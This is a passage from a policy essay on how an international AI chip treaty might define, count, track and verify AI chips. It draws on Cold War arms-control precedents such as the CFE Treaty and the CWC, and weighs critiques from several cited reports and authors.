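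Training runs need a similar adjustment. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching number formats. Better training software is a harder problem because it gets more out of the same chip and a hardware inspection would not reveal it.

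Finally, chips go out of date quickly. The 1990 tank list still included the T-34 from the Second World War, but few companies would train a new model on ten-year-old chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year.

### A general definition that outranks the numbers

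A chip treaty might cover any processor that can train or run large AI models efficiently. It would also set a TPP threshold, but the description would override the threshold if the two conflicted. The CFE Treaty's version of this rule was weak because the text never said that the description took precedence, and the country that owned a disputed tank could block a ruling.

Chip makers would try harder to design around the rule than tank builders did. No army is known to have designed a tank to stay just below the treaty's thresholds, whereas Nvidia designed the A800 and then the H20 around US export thresholds. A general definition based on a chip's role could have covered both chips, but that role is much harder to define than a tank's. Nearly every modern processor can run some AI model, and governments could disagree about which ones do so "efficiently", just as they could about what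 counts as a "high level" of protection for a tank. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead uses the criteria of US export controls, while noting that officials have already had to revise them.

START I offers a better model because it put the burden of proof on the owner. A new bomber with an area of more than 310 square metres counted as heavy unless its owner showed otherwise. A chip treaty could similarly presume that any processor packaged with high-bandwidth memory is an AI chip. The H100, H200 and H20 all have this fast, stacked memory beside the processor. Only three companies make it, and an owner would find it very hard to add after the chip leaves the packaging plant. The presumption would miss AI chips that keep their working memory on the processor itself, so the treaty would still need a performance test.

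### A list that covers every version

A type list would name the H100, its competitors and their successors. Under a type rule, every version of each chip would count until the parties agreed to an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security already combines a name with numbers in its January 2026 rule, which covers "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents".

A type rule would probably have made more difference to the export controls than any of the other older rules. Under it, the A800, H800 and H20 would all have counted as versions of already controlled chips from their first sale, without any new threshold.

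The CFE lists worked because armies had a limited number of tank types and kept them for decades. Frontier chips also come in few designs, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But chip designs don't stay in use for decades, so the parties would have to add new entries every year. As with tanks, an unlisted chip that meets the definition should still count, or a state could gain by blocking its addition to the list.

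The parties would also have to define when two chips are versions of one type. The obvious test is whether they use the same silicon design, but that would cover some gaming products. Nvidia, for example, uses one design for the RTX 4090 gaming card and the L40 data-centre card. Counting each version at its measured TPP would reduce this problem. A maker could then slow a chip down to make it count for less, but could not remove it from the count.

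Photographs would help little, because the chips sit inside closed servers. Serial numbers would have to replace them, as they did for recategorised helicopters under the CFE Treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its data centre. China makes AI chips too, so the system would also have to cover its factories.

### Gaming, scientific and older chips

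Inspectors could check that a look-alike under the CFE Treaty had no room for an infantry squad. A gaming card, however, differs from an AI chip only in degree. It does the same arithmetic more slowly and has less memory and slower links. A look-alike entry for gaming cards would therefore have to depend on how many one owner keeps together, much as the CWC's declaration thresholds depend on tonnes of chemicals. A household with one card would not have to report it, while a company with several hundred together would have to declare them but not move them to a monitored site.

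The value of this middle tier depends on whether anyone could pool consumer hardware to train a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that pooled gaming cards would pose "major problems" for verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that training across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible.

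So far the evidence favours the second view. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to a post on Astral Codex Ten, and it used specialised AI chips at separate sites. The post defends Plan A, the proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could use in secret. A single owner with a warehouse of gaming cards is a more realistic worry, because the cards can be wired together.

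Scientific computers do not belong on a look-alike list. Many contain the same chips that AI companies use, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. A weather service could get permission to run its forecasts on a computer that the treaty still covers.

An exemption for older chips would be even worse, because more chips would pass the age limit every year. An A100 has nearly a third of an H100's TPP, so 51 A100s exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The treaty could instead count old chips at their actual performance.

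### Disabling chips instead of destroying them

A state with too many chips might offer to disable some of their functions, as the Soviet Union did with the MT-LB's seats and the United States did with its Trident tubes. Both cases depended on how easily the owner could undo the change and whether others could confirm that the change was still in place. The table applies those two tests to chips, and its entries are inferences.

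| Change | How inspectors could check | To reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit set in software | Test the chip, though the result holds only for that day | Install other software |
| Cables between servers removed | Look | Plug them back in |
| Links disabled permanently inside the chip | Test a sample and compare it with factory records | Very hard, but the chip still computes at full speed |
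| Chips switched off in a monitored building | Cameras and power meters | Easy, but the monitors would notice |
| Chips destroyed | Watch, and record serial numbers | Buy new chips |

Lamberth and Scharre point out that a state could undo a software limit by installing an update as soon as the inspectors leave. They suggest monitoring the software continuously or building the limit into the hardware. Permanently disabling some of the links between chips would be a hardware limit, but the A800 had slower links and was still good at training, so this change would not justify excluding a chip from the count.

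Monitored shutdown and destruction are the only good options in the table. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as a last resort that works even where other monitoring leaves doubts. Destruction should also be easier to accept for chips than it was for tanks, because an army can use a tank for 40 years, while a chip loses much of its value within a few years. A state that scrapped its oldest chips would therefore give up fairly little. The ten years of open access that the CWC requires at converted chemical plants would outlast the useful life of most chips.

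Chip designers could also make the change before sale. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, one option under Plan A would be to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. The chips would still have to run games well, and games use much of the same arithmetic as AI training.

### Military and intelligence computers

After the Soviet Union moved army tanks to its navy, the 1991 settlement counted land-based equipment regardless of who commanded it. A chip treaty would need the same rule, or a government could exempt a data centre by transferring it to its defence ministry or a national laboratory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* covers every large cluster within a state's jurisdiction and forbids parties to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid the limit.

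Inspectors would find this rule harder to check than limits on naval tanks, because inspecting the tanks revealed little beyond their number and type. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who checked its use could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley wants monitoring channels that separate proof of compliance from other information and let the inspected state verify what information leaves the building. Daley concedes that whether such channels would work against a hostile state is conjecture.

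A limit on the number of chips would be easier for countries to accept than a limit on their use, because inspectors could count a military's chips without learning what it was training. The inspected country could screen off a classified military computer's software and network while inspectors matched the chips' serial numbers, much as New START let countries cover re-entry vehicles.

Each group could leave 430 naval aircraft out of the CFE count, and governments would probably want a similar allowance for chips at sites that they refused to open at all. It would have to be very small, because 10,000 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take less than two and a half days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run.

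### Chips in countries outside the treaty

An AI chip moved abroad keeps nearly all its value, since its owner or a customer can use it over the internet. The tanks that the Soviet Union sent beyond the Urals, by contrast, were much less useful so far from NATO's border. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found that at least 11 Chinese entities were seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

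A chip treaty with a boundary like the CFE's would therefore fail. A workable treaty would have to count computing power against the limit of the state whose organisations use it, as well as monitor where the chips are. The US rule on data centres already takes into account where customers have their headquarters. The treaty would also need a base date earlier than the start of the talks, because a government that expected a limit could fly its chips abroad within weeks, much faster than the Soviet Union moved its tanks.

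Some proposals would stop outsiders from getting chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* goes further and would deny non-members any AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

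Such rules are more practical for chips than they would have been for tanks because the chip supply chain depends on a few companies. Besides TSMC and the three memory makers, these include the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips would be enough today, since the parties could halt production if the tracking failed.

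Tracking new chips does not cover the millions already sold. It also gives the supplier countries a lot of bargaining power. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would want security guarantees, exemptions or access to technology in return for their help. This is a fair point, and it marks a difference from the CFE talks, where the states that made most of the tanks were already taking part.

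### A purpose test for computing

The CWC bans the use of any chemical as a poison, whether or not it is on a list. Chip treaties could likewise ban certain training runs on any hardware, including pooled gaming cards and whatever replaces the GPU. The drafts already do so in effect, because their limits on training operations do not depend on the type of chip. Lamberth and Scharre cite another precedent, the international ban on blinding lasers. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people but does not limit laser power, and it has been successful so far.

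Proving what a developer intends would be as hard as proving what an army intends to do with chlorine. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* avoids the question by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Other states would only have to show that an unauthorised training run above those limits took place.

That would still be hard, and harder for chips than for chemicals. Inspectors can compare how many tonnes of a chemical a plant received with how many it used, but computing does not use up chips. The same machine can forecast the weather by day and train a model at night. Laboratories can also test samples from victims of a nerve agent, whereas a secret training run might leave no evidence outside the building. A purpose test would give other states a legal case against a violation they had already found, but they would need the chip count to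 know where to look for one.

Challenge inspections would also need a state willing to request them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever used its right to request one under the CWC. AMC Insights (2026), a series published at Uppsala University, proposes a body modelled on the OPCW in which unusual computing patterns would trigger inspections automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. This might help when the suspected state has a powerful ally, but the parties would first have to agree on what counts as unusual.

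### Who can change the rules, and how fast

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to update the treaty's list of chemicals. In the 27 months after the first American chip rule, Nvidia released two rounds of chips designed to stay under the thresholds. Nvidia now aims to release new data-centre chips every year, so at least two new releases would usually come out before such a slow procedure finished.

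A fixed limit would weaken even without new products. If prices fall by 30 per cent a year, the cost of 16 H100-equivalents drops from $500,000 to about $225,000 in 27 months. Better software would weaken the limit further. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If language models improved at the same rate, a result that once took all the operations the limit allowed would take an eighth of them after 27 months.

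*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* replies that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use it to build defences, so a treaty only needs to govern the frontier as it moves. That may be enough for a treaty meant to manage competition, but not for those who believe that a particular level of AI would be fatal, since cheaper computing would eventually bring that level below any fixed limit.

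*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals in which both stop developing stronger AI but keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months, so a country that secretly resumed development would advance faster the later it started. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch the leader. After two years, it would need less than six months, which leaves the leader less time to respond. In Gan's example, both sides have reason to stay in the agreement for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a long pause should cap the number of chips as well as their use.

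Who may block an update matters as much as how quickly it can be made. Any member of the CFE Treaty could block one, while the CWC's parties can add a chemical by a two-thirds vote. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls by consensus. Russia has been accused of blocking changes to the group's lists.

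The two draft AI treaties take opposite approaches to who approves changes. Scher and colleagues leave the decision to the United States and China at first, arguing that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* has a council of 15. If its members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides, so neither the United States nor China could block a change alone. This would be very fast, but neither country is likely to let other states reduce the permitted size of its data centres that quickly.

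A veto would do less harm if tighter limits stayed in force until the council voted them down. Both drafts instead let emergency changes lapse unless the council approves them. A fixed schedule, like the CFE Treaty's reduction deadlines, might avoid most of the votes. The treaty could lower the permitted cluster size by a set percentage each year. The parties would bargain over the percentage only once, before they knew which of their own products it would affect.

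### Whether chips are enough like weapons

Supporters of AI arms control usually start with the hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in time. International coordination has some support in the industry. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research this way.

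The same review lists two weaknesses in the nuclear analogy. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Factory records therefore matter more than detectors. The review also notes that nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a trained model, which others can copy. Running a copied model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a chip treaty has to work before the training run finishes.

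Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control for AI. They expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. They also call it a "category error" to count and cap a general-purpose technology. They point out that a model can switch from writing a legal brief to writing a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access.

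A treaty would count chips to limit training, since a fixed number of chips can supply only a fixed number of chip-hours, though they are right that a chip count does not measure what people do with a finished model. Their own policy also depends on knowing where the chips are. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and the Chinese cloud tenders, as evidence that chips get past controls. Both are failures of export controls, which they want to extend. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they cannot track them well enough for an embargo either, although an embargo does not need China's consent.

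The prediction that China would cheat is harder to answer because the treaty record includes serious violations. Daley sets the more modest aim of detecting consequential cheating early enough to respond. Used this way, the analogy with arms control is "methodological, not strategic". It helps analysts think about inspection and secrecy without assuming that AI rivals would accept parity as the nuclear powers sometimes did.

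*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) raises a different objection, based on research into why arms control is rare. Treaties tend to succeed when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian goods and when the weapon is separate from the civilian economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to identify, and biotechnology fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. That seems about right for clusters of 10,000 chips, but a cluster of 16 is much closer to a fermenter.

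Friedman's main criticism of Plan A would apply even if chips could be counted perfectly. Monitoring can show whether a state is keeping an agreement, but does not give the state a reason to keep it. Friedman argues that China would not accept a permanent American lead and that the United States would not give its lead up. Friedman also notes that, in Plan A's own analysis, the agreement has about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. This is a fair reply to the objection that the plan is unlikely, but it leaves open what each side would get. Friedman would begin with notifications, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

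A smaller first step would still require the parties to agree on how large a hidden cluster they could tolerate. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political choices rather than seismologists' estimates. Choosing between a limit of 16 H100-equivalents and one of 10,000 would also be political, because the lower limit stops more training but requires inspectors to look inside far more buildings.
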